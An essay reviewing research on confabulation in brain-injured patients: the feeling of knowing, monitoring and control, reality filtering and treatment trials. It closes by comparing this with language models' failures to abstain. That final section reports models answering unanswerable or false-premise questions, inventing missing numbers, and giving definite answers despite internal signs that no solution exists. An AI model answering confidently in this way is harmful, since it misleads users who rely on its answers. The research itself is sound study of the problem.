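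If that division is right, a poor feeling of knowing cannot by itself explain confabulation. It could make a patient search too long or give up too soon, but Henry already had an answer and needed to judge whether it was right. Schnyer's patients could make this judgement, although their damage was in the region that a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery often injures.

### Where the feeling comes from

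The feeling of knowing can also mislead people with undamaged brains, because it does not come from inspecting the missing memory. Hart originally proposed that people survey their memory and sense that the answer is there. Fleming and Dolan contrast this with inferential accounts, in which people rely on clues that may be only loosely related to the answer. If people had direct access to the answer, a mismatch between their feeling of knowing and what they actually know would be hard to produce, but several experiments have produced one.

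Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on multiplication and other arithmetic problems with two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27, and repeated some of them many times. Before answering each problem, participants had 850 milliseconds to say whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to calculate it. They felt they knew an answer more often when they did know it. Direct access to the answer in memory could explain this result, but familiarity with the numbers could also explain it, because anyone who has seen a problem many times has also seen its numbers many times. Reder and Ritter therefore varied how often people saw the complete problem and how often they saw its parts.

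People who had often seen the numbers in a problem tended to feel that they could retrieve the answer, even if they had not learned it. Familiarity with the numbers predicted this feeling better than having learned the answer did. Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing does not come simply from starting to retrieve the answer.

Schwartz and Metcalfe found a similar result with word pairs in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. People learned pairs in which the first word would later be the cue and the second the answer. Some participants generated the second word themselves instead of reading it, which helped them recall it but did not change their feeling of knowing. Rating the first word for pleasantness beforehand increased the feeling of knowing but did not improve recall.

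Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, found that people gave higher feeling-of-knowing ratings when a question appeared in a familiar setting, and higher still when they had learned the material in that setting. A familiar setting also affected how long they kept searching for answers they didn't find.

People may judge whether they know an answer from fragments of it, such as its first letter or a vague idea of its meaning, as well as from familiarity. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, asked 26 people for such partial knowledge after each failure to recall. People whose fragments were accurate were more likely to recognise the answer afterwards. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether the accuracy of the fragments affects the feeling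 of knowing. If it does not, false fragments will make people feel they know something just as true ones do.

In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics to Feelings of Knowing*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) proposed that the two clues work in sequence, starting with familiarity with the question. If familiarity is low, people do not search much further and feel that they don't know. If it is high, they search their memory, and whatever they find contributes to their feeling of knowing.

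This order of events helps explain which questions confabulating patients answer. "Premont" would fail at the first stage. Marilyn Monroe's name should pass it, but the search for her father's job brings up little. A question about yesterday also passes, and the search then brings up old routines. A patient might therefore have a strong feeling of knowing about yesterday even if the process that produces that feeling is working normally and only its input is wrong.

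None of these studies tested that explanation on patients, and Hart's method would make such a test difficult, because a patient who has just described a trip to work does not think their recall has failed. Researchers could count the false answer as a failure and ask for a prediction anyway, but the patient would be predicting whether they would recognise an answer they believe they have already given.

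### What is missing for confabulating patients

Gilboa and colleagues wrote in 2006 that little was known about the feeling of knowing in confabulation. The studies above do not fill this gap. The Korsakoff patients come closest, since many people with the syndrome confabulate at some stage, but Shimamura and Squire selected them for their diagnosis, not for confabulation. LM and C both had Korsakoff's syndrome but differed greatly in how readily they answered impossible questions, so an average for the syndrome is a poor guide to the patients who fail to say "I don't know".

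The most relevant study would compare confabulating and non-confabulating patients with similar memory and similar frontal damage. They would rate their feeling of knowing for answers they could not recall and their confidence in answers they gave. If the confabulating patients' ratings were poor only for confidence, this would explain why they decline to say who Princess Lolita is yet give false accounts of yesterday.

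Research on monkeys makes such a split plausible. *Mnemonic introspection in macaques is dependent on superior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* describes two studies in which researchers temporarily inactivated parts of the prefrontal cortex and had the monkeys bet on their own memory decisions. An animal that knows when its memory is good will bet more on the decisions it bases on that memory. The upper part of the prefrontal cortex mattered for judging memories of objects the monkeys had seen, while the front part mattered for "awareness of ignorance", the paper's term for, roughly, recognizing that something is new to them.

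If human brains are organised in the same way, an injury could spare a person's sense that they have never heard of something and still ruin their judgement of the memories that come to mind. Most confabulating patients show this pattern. But a monkey that bets correctly on unfamiliar pictures is doing something much simpler than a person who realises that they cannot know what they did on 13 March 1985.

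### Judging an answer and deciding whether to give it

Hebscher's study tests the judgement that confabulating patients seem to get wrong, although it does not measure the feeling of knowing. The team included Gilboa, as well as Goldsmith, who had devised the two-round method with Koriat. They gave general-knowledge questions to patients with prefrontal damage. In the forced round, which measured monitoring, the patients chose an answer to every question and rated the probability that it was correct. In the free round, which measured control, they decided which of these answers to withhold.

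The researchers then used voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping to look for the damage responsible. This method divides brain scans into small cubes and, for each cube, compares the scores of patients with and without damage there. Poor monitoring was associated with damage to the subcallosal part of the vmPFC, which lies below the front end of the thick band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. When the damage also extended to the posterior orbitofrontal cortex, control was poor as well.

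Hebscher and colleagues also borrowed an idea from research on decisions about value. When people rate how much they like something, they are usually surest of ratings near either end of the scale and least sure in the middle, so a graph of their certainty against the rating is a U-shaped, or quadratic, curve. Activity in the vmPFC follows this certainty even when nobody asks people how sure they are. The researchers reasoned that memory might work the same way. Someone who gives an answer a 95 or 5 per cent chance of being right can easily decide whether to accept it, but the decision is hard for someone who gives it 50 per cent.

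The study found a quadratic relationship between the patients' probability ratings and the second-order process, which underlies the decision to give or withhold an answer. Damage to the vmPFC weakened this relationship. That fits better with a failure of control in which decisions depend less on the ratings than with a low report criterion alone. A low criterion would lower the rating at which a patient starts to answer, but the decisions would still follow the ratings closely.

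The study also compared patients who were still confabulating spontaneously, patients who had stopped and patients who had never confabulated. Current confabulators were worse at both monitoring and control than patients who had never confabulated. Former confabulators were also worse at monitoring, but their control was intact. Because the patients who had never confabulated also had brain damage, brain damage in general cannot explain these differences.

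The former confabulators are the most informative group because their monitoring was still impaired although they had stopped confabulating. Poor monitoring therefore does not seem to be enough to keep confabulation going. Intact control may explain why they stopped, since it could reduce false answers even when the monitoring signal is weak. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 possible answers come to a patient's mind, 50 right and 50 wrong, and that the patient feels confident about 35 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The AUROC is then only 0.70. Giving only the confident answers, rather than all 100, would still reduce the number of wrong answers from 50 to 15, though the patient would also withhold 15 right ones.

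This works only because the example still includes a weak signal. So if control protects former confabulators, their damaged monitoring must still provide some useful information, or they must have another way to tell when to be careful. For instance, they might have learned from their families that they often get things wrong.

The former and current confabulators were different people, so the study did not observe anyone's control recovering. The current confabulators may instead have had larger lesions. Monitoring might fail after moderate damage, and control only after more severe damage. Recovery would then depend on the extent of the injury, and intact control would be a sign of a milder case. Testing the same patients soon after their injury and again after they stopped confabulating would help distinguish between these explanations.

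The lesion map has a similar weakness. Poor control appeared with damage beyond that associated with poor monitoring, but a burst aneurysm seldom damages only one of two neighbouring regions. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, explain that it may also cut some or all of the pathways between the vmPFC and the hippocampus, so a deficit may come from a lost connection as much as from the lost tissue. Surgeons often close the aneurysm with a metal clip, which can rule out an MRI scan and make the damage hard to see in detail. The vmPFC also has no clear anatomical boundaries.

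Still, the location fits well with clinical experience, since Schnider traces behaviourally spontaneous confabulation to a failure of reality filtering in the same posterior orbitofrontal region. Hebscher's group instead relates the region to choice, because in ordinary decisions it helps people choose between options, while the subcallosal region helps them work out what the options are worth. We cannot use general-knowledge questions to decide between these explanations, because a patient who confuses past and present can still correctly name the largest planet, which is the same today as it was 30 years ago.

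General knowledge is easier for confabulating patients than events in their own lives. Hebscher's patients had poor monitoring and control even on this easier material, which suggests a general problem with judging answers. The study does not show how large the problem is when patients are asked what they did yesterday. The patients also chose from answers the researchers gave them, and a false memory of one's own may feel quite different from a wrong option on a list.

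Hebscher's results are hard to reconcile with the division between inner and outer frontal cortex. A probability rating for an answer already chosen is a confidence judgement, which on Fleming and Dolan's account should depend on the outer part. Schnyer's patients, who had damage to the right vmPFC, made such judgements normally, but in Hebscher's patients, damage to the subcallosal part of the vmPFC impaired these judgements. Both results could be right if Schnyer's patients had less subcallosal damage, which is easily possible because the vmPFC is so loosely defined. Confabulation may matter too, since Hebscher's study deliberately included patients who confabulate, and it is the better guide to such patients.

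### Could monitoring be intact and control fail?

None of the groups in these studies had good monitoring and poor control. A patient with that pattern would rate a false answer as probably wrong and give it anyway, with nothing to gain, which would correspond most closely to an unused signal. Hebscher's current confabulators fit the pattern only in part. They had a control problem, so misplaced confidence only partly explains their failure to withhold answers, but their monitoring was also poor, so they did not have a good signal to use.

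Fleming and Dolan give a reason to expect that nobody will find the pure pattern, in which a patient can report on their own performance but cannot control it. They propose that the brain first monitors and adjusts its performance in loops that need not be conscious, and that the outer front part of the prefrontal cortex then uses information from these loops to produce a judgement that a person can report. If they are right, people who cannot control something should also be unable to report on it, though they might control things that they cannot report on.

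One patient with a large injury to the left prefrontal cortex took the Stroop test, which asks people to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The patient adjusted to the harder items as healthy people do, and brain recordings showed a normal response to the conflict between word and colour. But the patient could not report any change in how much effort the test took. Skilled typists without any injury show something similar. They adjust their typing after mistakes they haven't noticed, yet accept the blame for errors an experimenter has secretly added on the screen.

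In these cases, behaviour responds to a signal that the person cannot describe, which is the reverse of an unused signal. A spoken rating is therefore less conclusive evidence that the signal is missing, because a patient might rate a false answer as certain and still hesitate over it. Hebscher's free round would detect some of this, because a patient who acted on an unspoken doubt would withhold answers they had rated highly.

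Fleming and Dolan's prediction may not hold for speech. Adjusting to a harder item on the Stroop test is a different kind of control from withholding an answer, and someone who reports a doubt could still fail to withhold the answer. Nelson and Narens's framework allows this, because it treats judging an answer and acting on the judgement as logically independent. The patient to test would have damage to the posterior orbitofrontal cortex and an intact subcallosal region. The macaque research found that monkeys' ability to judge their own memory depended on the upper outer prefrontal cortex, not on the orbitofrontal cortex. If the same is true of people, such a patient should rate answers normally, and the free round would show whether they could act on the ratings.

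Frontal damage can also make people report too little. Fleming and Dolan describe patients with injuries to the outer front part of the prefrontal cortex who identified a briefly shown image as well as healthy people did, but needed a stronger image before they would say they had seen it. A patient with the same problem in memory would say "I don't know" too often, which would not count as confabulation.

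## Why do patients accept false memories as true?

Confabulating patients usually have as strong a feeling of rightness about false memories as about true ones. The slower checks that might expose the false memories either do not begin or do not change the patient's mind. Researchers disagree about which step fails, and therefore about whether these patients feel any doubt they could act on.

Henry, who thought he had been married for four months, noticed that something was odd about his answers. Moscovitch, who calls him HW, prints the 1987 interview in *Confabulation*. Henry was 61 and had widespread damage to both frontal lobes after surgeons clipped an aneurysm. Before the interviewer had pointed out any problem, Henry said that he had four children, laughed and added, "Not bad for 4 months!" Later the interviewer asked whether it all sounded a little strange, and Henry agreed. But when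 he heard that he had been married for more than 30 years according to his records, he did not find that more reasonable, and he said that he really believed in the four months.

Henry protected the belief by inventing more facts besides the adoptions. He said that this was his second marriage and that the first had been two years ago, when he was 50. Moscovitch calls "4 months" a primary confabulation, meaning an honest answer to a question. Moscovitch's term for the later inventions is secondary confabulations, which explain away the problems caused by the primary one. Secondary confabulations do cover something up, as the gap-filling hypothesis holds, but a wish to cover something up cannot explain why Henry first said four months.

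Henry's agreement that his story was strange is weak evidence of doubt, because he was answering a leading question and some patients drop a story out of deference to the examiner. His laugh is better evidence because it was unprompted. He was also not generally compliant, since he twice rejected the figure of 30 years. He could evidently see that two of his beliefs clashed, but this did not make him less sure of the false one.

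### How a memory gets checked

Moscovitch's explanation, the strategic retrieval account, distinguishes two ways of retrieving a memory. In associative retrieval, a specific cue brings a memory to mind more or less automatically, as a question about your wife's name usually does. Strategic retrieval takes effort. Someone trying to remember what they did last Tuesday may have to start from what they usually do on Tuesdays, then think of what was different last week, and keep going until one of these thoughts cues the memory.

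When a memory comes to mind in either way, strategic processes check whether it answers the question and fits with other things the person knows. If it fails either check, the person searches again or gives up.

Later versions of the account add a faster check. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, describe how Moscovitch's group in Toronto divided monitoring into two stages. First, at a very early, preconscious stage, the brain registers how relevant a memory is to the question, which produces the feeling of rightness. Then comes slower, deliberate verification. The feeling of rightness, unlike the feeling of knowing, is therefore about an answer that has already come to mind.

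The account explains silence as well as false answers. A patient confabulates when a faulty memory comes to mind and is not checked properly. If the cue brings up no memory and the patient does not search for one strategically, the patient gives no answer or says very little. Moscovitch reports that such omissions are the most common error in confabulating patients and occur even when patients could easily have found the answer with a suitable strategy.

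A healthy person asked about 13 March 1985 says "I don't know" after realising that nobody could remember such a day. A confabulating patient may say it only because nothing came to mind and they stopped searching. If so, the patients' many correct "I don't know" answers to impossible questions do not show that they can assess what they don't know.

### Judging details of familiar stories

In 2006 Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues tested the checking stage in four confabulating patients, eight patients who had had similar aneurysms, and healthy people. In their third experiment, participants had to tell true details from both plausible and implausible false ones. Rejecting a plausible false detail may take a careful comparison with what one knows, because it resembles the truth, whereas an implausible one should feel wrong at once.

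Accepting a false detail is called a false alarm. False alarms alone do not show that monitoring has failed, because people who have forgotten a story also make them and may know that they are guessing. If their monitoring works, they should be less confident in their false alarms than in their correct answers. The confabulating patients were equally confident whether they were right or wrong, like System A, whose constant confidence gave it an AUROC of 0.5.

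The researchers measured confidence on a scale with only two levels, however, which can hide smaller differences in confidence. Suppose a patient feels 95 per cent sure of every right answer and 75 per cent sure of every wrong one. Confidence then separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so the AUROC is 1. But if the patient can report only high or low confidence, and calls everything above 50 per cent high, all the answers get the same rating and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The result therefore shows that the patients did not have strong doubts about their false alarms. They may have had weak doubts or none, and with only four confabulating patients it is hard to say how common either is.

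In Gilboa's study, as Nahum and colleagues summarise it, patients who acted on their confabulations also got more details wrong than other patients when they recited fairy tales and Bible stories. Most people learn these stories in childhood and know them well, so a problem limited to recent events or to the patient's own life would not explain the errors.

Further evidence comes from a test of general knowledge. Many healthy people will accept a statement that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, although they know that it was Noah. In *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010), Kan and colleagues gave such statements to confabulating patients, other patients and healthy people, varying how closely the false detail was related to the true one, from very similar to unrelated. Participants only had to judge the statements, so they had to search their memory little compared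 with answering an open question.

In all the groups, the illusion depended on how similar the false detail was to the true one. Both groups of patients had more trouble than healthy people with false details related to the true ones, as Moses is to Noah. But only the confabulating patients accepted unrelated details unusually often. Kan and colleagues interpret this with a two-process model of monitoring, in which a fast process normally rejects obvious mismatches and a slow one deals with near misses. On this account, brain damage often weakens the slow process, and in confabulation the fast process fails as well.

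An urge to fill gaps explains the result poorly, because the statements left no gap to fill. The experiment also tests more directly than most whether a signal is missing. A person who knows about Noah knows enough to notice the error, but the patients who accepted a completely unrelated name apparently did not use that knowledge. It did not give them the sense that something was wrong, as it should have.

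### Memories that no longer apply

Schnider's explanation concerns only patients who act on their confabulations. The retired psychiatrist who left therapy sessions to see her own patients had once had patients, so her memory was in a sense accurate but out of date. Schnider holds that everyone's brain brings up memories and plans that do not apply to the present, and that a healthy orbitofrontal cortex suppresses them. According to Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, this happens before the person consciously recognises what the memory is. Recordings of brain activity show a sign of the suppression 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory comes up. If this reality filtering fails, an old memory feels like part of the present, so the patient has no reason to doubt it.

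Nahum and colleagues tested the idea with a repeated-picture task. Participants see a series of line drawings and have to point out each one that recurs. Between 45 minutes and an hour later, they see the same drawings in a different order and must ignore the earlier series, pointing out only drawings that recur within the new one. The first run tests whether a person can recognise a picture, and the second tests whether they can tell that a picture is familiar from the earlier run.

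The score, called temporal context confusion, is

TCC = (false positives in run 2 ÷ hits in run 2) − (false positives in run 1 ÷ hits in run 1).

A hit is a recurrence that the person correctly identifies, and there can be up to 40 per run. A false positive is a first appearance that the person mistakes for a recurrence, and there can be up to 80. Someone with 30 hits in each run, and three false positives in the first run and 18 in the second, would score 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. With nine false positives in the second run, the score would be 0.2. In earlier studies by the same group, healthy people and patients who did not confabulate scored below 0.3, while patients who acted on their confabulations scored 0.3 or more.

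The 2012 study also included a task that required giving up an expectation. Participants repeatedly saw the same two faces and predicted which one would have a black disc on its nose. After four to six correct choices, the disc moved to the other face. When it failed to appear on the face they had chosen, participants were supposed to switch.

| Measure (mean) | Patients who acted on confabulations | Other amnesic patients |
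|---|---|---|
| Temporal context confusion | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Stayed with the old face after the disc moved | 74% | 24% |
| Orientation (out of 20) | 9.3 | 16.6 |

All three differences were clearly significant. The two groups recognised pictures about equally well in the first run, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the difference in confusion. A patient who keeps choosing the old face resembles one who keeps leaving for work but never finds a workplace.

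The study probably overstates how well the tasks identify patients who act on their confabulations. Failures to switch faces, combined with a test of delayed recall, correctly classified all ten of these patients and 89 per cent of the others, but the researchers chose these measures using the same patients they then classified. Ten of the 29 patients had also taken part in the researchers' earlier study of the same ability. The spread of the confusion scores suggests that the two groups' scores overlapped. Nahum and colleagues accept that this score alone may be unreliable when the severity of amnesia varies between patients, as Gilboa's group had found.

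Patients whose reality filtering fails do not always give false answers. Nahum and colleagues mention rare patients who fail the tasks and act inappropriately in hospital but hardly speak, so they do not confabulate.

The best evidence that reality filtering can fail by itself comes from a lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain regions that include those for memory. In a 2010 report by Schnider's group, the lawyer failed the reality filtering tasks but did not confabulate on tasks of strategic retrieval. Nahum and colleagues cite the case to show that even patients who are extremely confused about reality need not say anything false about general knowledge. Gilboa's group regards reality filtering as one part of strategic retrieval, and could reply that only this part had failed. Even so, the case shows that a person can be deeply mistaken about their own situation while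 their checks on other knowledge work well enough.

If Schnider is right, these patients should answer falsely when a question brings up something that used to be true, such as a job or a daily routine. They should say "I don't know" when it brings up nothing, because the filter then has nothing to let through. This fits C, who said that a job he had held 30 years earlier was his job last year. But patients with higher confusion scores also tended to answer more questions about things that do not exist (a correlation of 0.43), which fits less well. The man who thought he was a spy again contributed to this correlation, with a high confusion score of 0.57.

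### A distorted sense of personal time

Dalla Barba and La Corte trace the problem to temporal consciousness. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, they define this as the form of consciousness that lets people remember their own past, orient themselves in the present and foresee their future. They distinguish it from knowing consciousness, which deals with impersonal facts, including facts about the world's past and future. In their view, amnesic patients whose hippocampus is destroyed on both sides have lost temporal consciousness, while confabulating patients still have it in a distorted form.

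In one form of this distortion, patients mistake a habit for a single event. The resulting memories are so ordinary that a listener may have no reason to question them. While waiting for a brain scan, a patient called MG told the radiologist that he had come to hospital with a friend who was being admitted to the neurology department. He said the neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, although the friend did not exist.

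MG's story shows a limit of the slow check in the strategic retrieval account. Nothing in the story was implausible, so MG could have examined it carefully and still believed it. Because the check compares a memory with other beliefs, he would have needed an accurate idea of why he was in hospital to reject the story. Other patients should have had a correct belief to check against. CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, said her illness had begun with a sore throat that kept her away from school, and that her mother had called the doctor. Her own age would have been enough to refute this.

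*Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient who fits the theory closely. TA had chronic amnesia after an aneurysm on his right internal carotid artery burst. He confabulated about his own past, the current time and place, and his future, but not about general knowledge, and he could make sensible predictions about the future of the world. Nahum and colleagues found a similar tendency with a questionnaire, in which 18 of 19 patients confabulated about their own lives or their whereabouts, but only five did so about general knowledge.

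Moscovitch considered older theories of this kind and argued that a disturbed sense of time is a symptom of confabulation, not its cause. Putting events in the wrong order can create a false story from true pieces, but it does not explain outright inventions or mistakes about history and geography. The results from Bible stories and the Moses statements support him. Dalla Barba and La Corte can reply that fantastic inventions are rare, making up less than 5 per cent of confabulations in their studies, and that most patients' general knowledge is relatively intact.

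The theory also predicts that confabulating patients always have at least part of the hippocampus intact on one side of the brain. Dalla Barba and La Corte maintain that this is the case, and they cite a review of 79 cases in which no patient had hippocampal damage. TA's right hippocampus was damaged, which is compatible with the prediction as long as the left one worked. If Dalla Barba and La Corte are right, patients need part of the brain's memory system to produce a false memory, and people who have lost all of it have nothing to report.

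A distorted sense of personal time should make patients fail to say "I don't know" more often to impossible questions about their own lives than to impossible questions about the world. Kopelman's patients C and AB both showed this difference, but so did E, who did not confabulate about ordinary events, and most patients decline both kinds of question. The theory explains why false answers are more common for personal questions better than it explains why patients rarely give one when asked about a date in 1985.

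### Replying without trying to remember

All three accounts assume that the patient brought a memory to mind. Zannino's group doubted that M.L. had done so. In a passage that The Psychologist quotes, they suggested that confabulating patients more generally may use "some other less demanding mental process" instead of recollection. They also thought that M.L. had a compulsion to reply aloud. Such a patient might answer a question about yesterday the way other people continue a story, by saying something that fits the wording of the question.

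On its own, this account predicts that a patient will hardly ever say "I don't know". It would also make the feeling of rightness irrelevant, because the patient would have no memory to feel sure or unsure about. It describes M.L. well, but very few patients behave like M.L., and it does not explain why the rest answer some questions and decline others. It also cannot easily explain Henry, who gave his sons' approximate ages correctly but got the length of his marriage wrong in the same conversation. He must have been using his memory for at least some replies.

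Of these accounts, strategic retrieval covers the most evidence, since it allows for errors about stories and general facts as well as about the patient's own life. This is partly because the account is broad, with several stages that could each fail. Reality filtering makes more precise predictions about who will act on false memories, but it was never meant to explain every false answer. In both accounts, the error occurs before the patient consciously evaluates the memory, so the patient starts out wrongly confident in it. Attempts at treatment provide the best evidence on the separate question of whether a patient could still come to doubt the memory if pushed to question it.

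### Teaching patients to check their answers

Triviño and colleagues summarise two early treatments, each of a single patient. Dayus and Van den Broek treated a man who swore and confabulated a great deal. They assumed that both habits came from poor self-monitoring, so they taught him to press a hand-held clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, and rewarded him for doing so. After 51 sessions over three months he also confabulated less, although nobody had corrected his confabulations directly. Del Grosso and colleagues had a patient compare the confabulations in a diary with what had really happened. This patient improved after 76 sessions but was also receiving conventional rehabilitation, so the diary may not have caused the improvement.

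Triviño's group then ran a trial with 20 confabulating patients, all of whom acted on their false memories. Ten received treatment at once and ten waited three weeks. In each of nine sessions, the patients learned 12 items, such as pictures, news stories and facts about their own lives, then recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist corrected every error and showed the patient the original material as proof. She also instructed patients to think before they answered and told them that "if you do not remember, not answering is better than guessing".

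To measure progress, the therapist used separate material and gave no corrections. The table shows the average number of replies of each kind.

| Reply | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Right answer | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

By these averages, 42 per cent of the treated patients' answers were right before treatment and 84 per cent afterwards. The waiting group got slightly worse. Its patients left fewer questions unanswered the second time, but they gave more false answers and almost no more right ones. Triviño and colleagues suspect that leaving confabulations uncorrected encourages more of them. Alternatively, patients may have been readier to reply because the test used the same material both times and had become familiar.

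The treated patients gave 22 fewer confabulations and about 21 more right answers, and they left slightly fewer questions unanswered. A higher report criterion alone cannot explain this, because patients who had only become more cautious would have left about 22 more questions unanswered. Caution may still have helped, because someone who does not settle for the first thing that comes to mind has time to find a better answer. But the therapist also told patients to pay closer attention to the material, so they may just have learned it better, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

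A recognition test, in which patients had to pick out 16 previously learned words from a longer list, measured their judgement more directly. Among the 15 patients who eventually had the treatment, the number of right words picked hardly changed, from 12.6 before it to 13.2 afterwards, but the number of wrong words fell from 12.5 to 7.4. If they had only become more cautious, they would have picked fewer right words too. They had become better at telling studied words from new ones, even though their recall of the list had not significantly improved. The researchers did not repeat the test in patients who were only waiting for treatment, so part of the improvement may come from taking it twice.

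The benefits seem to have extended to daily life. In an interview similar to the Confabulation Battery, the average number of confabulations fell from 17.4 to 7.4, and 13 of the 15 treated patients stopped acting on false memories. But the relatives and therapists who reported the changes in behaviour knew that the patients had been treated, and only five patients had a later follow-up. The trial also excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, and half of its patients had had strokes on the right side of the brain, so the results may not apply to Korsakoff's syndrome or to aneurysms like Henry's.

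Triviño and colleagues argue that nine sessions could not have rebuilt a mental process destroyed by injury, and conclude that the patients could still check their memories but did not start checking. In their explanation, a healthy person begins to check when two possible memories compete and cause uncertainty. In a confabulating patient, one memory dominates without competition, so the patient feels no uncertainty and does not check. The treatment gave patients a reason to check even when they felt sure, because a therapist had repeatedly proved them wrong. This would also help explain how Hebscher's former confabulators could have stopped confabulating while their monitoring was still poor.

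The speed of the recovery suggests that patients already had the ability to doubt their false memories but were not using it before treatment. If so, they had no doubt to ignore. But they could also have learned a new habit that makes up for a lost ability. Triviño and colleagues report that after treatment, patients expressed little certainty about the few confabulations they still gave, so by then they had some warning and sometimes answered despite it. Confidence ratings for every answer before the first session would show whether some of that doubt was already present, but the trial's outcome measures did not include any.

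## When do language models answer questions they should decline?

Language models are most likely to decline a question when nobody knows the answer, as with an open scientific problem. They are much more likely to answer when a question lacks a detail they need, rests on a false assumption or is about an obscure fact. Their failure to abstain is therefore selective, like that of most confabulating patients. It also varies greatly between models, and by late 2026 a few models rarely gave a wrong answer when they did not have the right one.

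Abstention can be right for three reasons. The question may be one that no one can answer, such as who will win an election 20 years from now. It may leave out information needed to answer it. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. Or the question may have a definite answer that the model does not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton.

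A helpful model would say that nobody can know the election result, ask how much the dog weighs, and either look up the heating value or admit that it does not know.

### Questions with no good direct answer

Kirichenko's team at Meta combined 20 sets of questions that contained more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, which the team sorted into six types. They gave the questions to 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best.

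| Type | Why a direct answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | An unsolved problem |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | A recent event |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | A moral dilemma on which people disagree |
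| Underspecified context | The accompanying information is incomplete | A medical exam question without the patient's details |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | A question that depends on an unnamed country |

Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, adding a serious caveat and pointing out a false assumption. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human judges 88 per cent of the time. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

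The scores ranged from nearly perfect to nearly zero, depending on the questions. Models did best on a set that included future events and unsolved problems. They did worst on medical exam questions from which the researchers had removed everything about the patient. Questions about the unknown may be easier because their wording often shows that nobody knows the answer, whereas the medical questions still look like ordinary exam questions.

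The medical questions were also multiple choice, a format in which some models hardly ever decline. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four small models 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, then repeated the questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. The average share of wrong answers fell only from 40 to 38 per cent. On one test, a Qwen model from Alibaba replaced a wrong answer with "I don't know" twice and with another of the original options 21 times. In several combinations of model and test, the model never chose "I don't know".

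Small size alone may not explain this. GPT-4o declined more than half of its questions in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, but they had also told it to be careful. In AbstentionBench, size made almost no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained on 66, 64 and 68 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

### The effect of reasoning training

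Training a model to reason at length before answering had a much larger effect than model size. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each of two reasoning models with the ordinary model it was made from. The table shows averages across the sets of questions for s1.1, made from Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3, alongside those for the original models.

| Model | Right answers to answerable questions, % | Abstentions on unanswerable questions, % |
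|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B | 80 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 81 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 69 |
| o1 | 80 | 66 |

The paper reports that abstention fell by an average of 24 per cent, but the table shows that the fall was 24 percentage points. The two models lost 28 and 20 points, or 39 and 30 per cent of their earlier abstentions. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, the subjects that such training focuses on. When a problem lacked a number, they often invented one and used it to solve the problem.

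When the researchers let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite, correct answers cause the problem. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about reinforcement learning in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. If only success earns a reward, even an attempt that will probably fail has a higher expected reward than a safe fallback. However, s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill learned by imitating other models' worked solutions, so such rewards could have affected them only indirectly. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model before and after reinforcement learning of this kind, and its abstention rate fell only from 67 to 66 per cent.

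OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstains about as often as ordinary models. But without results for o1 from before its reasoning training, it is unclear whether the training made it worse at abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can have internal signs that a problem has no solution and still give a definite answer.

### Invented things and false assumptions

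One question that Schnider's group asked patients, "Who is Princess Lolita?", falsely assumes that she exists. AbstentionBench contains several sets of questions with false assumptions, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often accepted the assumption and answered. Even Qwen2.5 32B, the best model overall, was inconsistent. The bigger commercial models were not reliably better, although o1 did better than GPT-4o on two of these sets.

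Most false assumptions do not come with a clue like the unfamiliar name "Premont". A question about winged leopards uses only familiar words, so a model has to notice that the words do not fit together. This makes the task more like judging the Moses statements.

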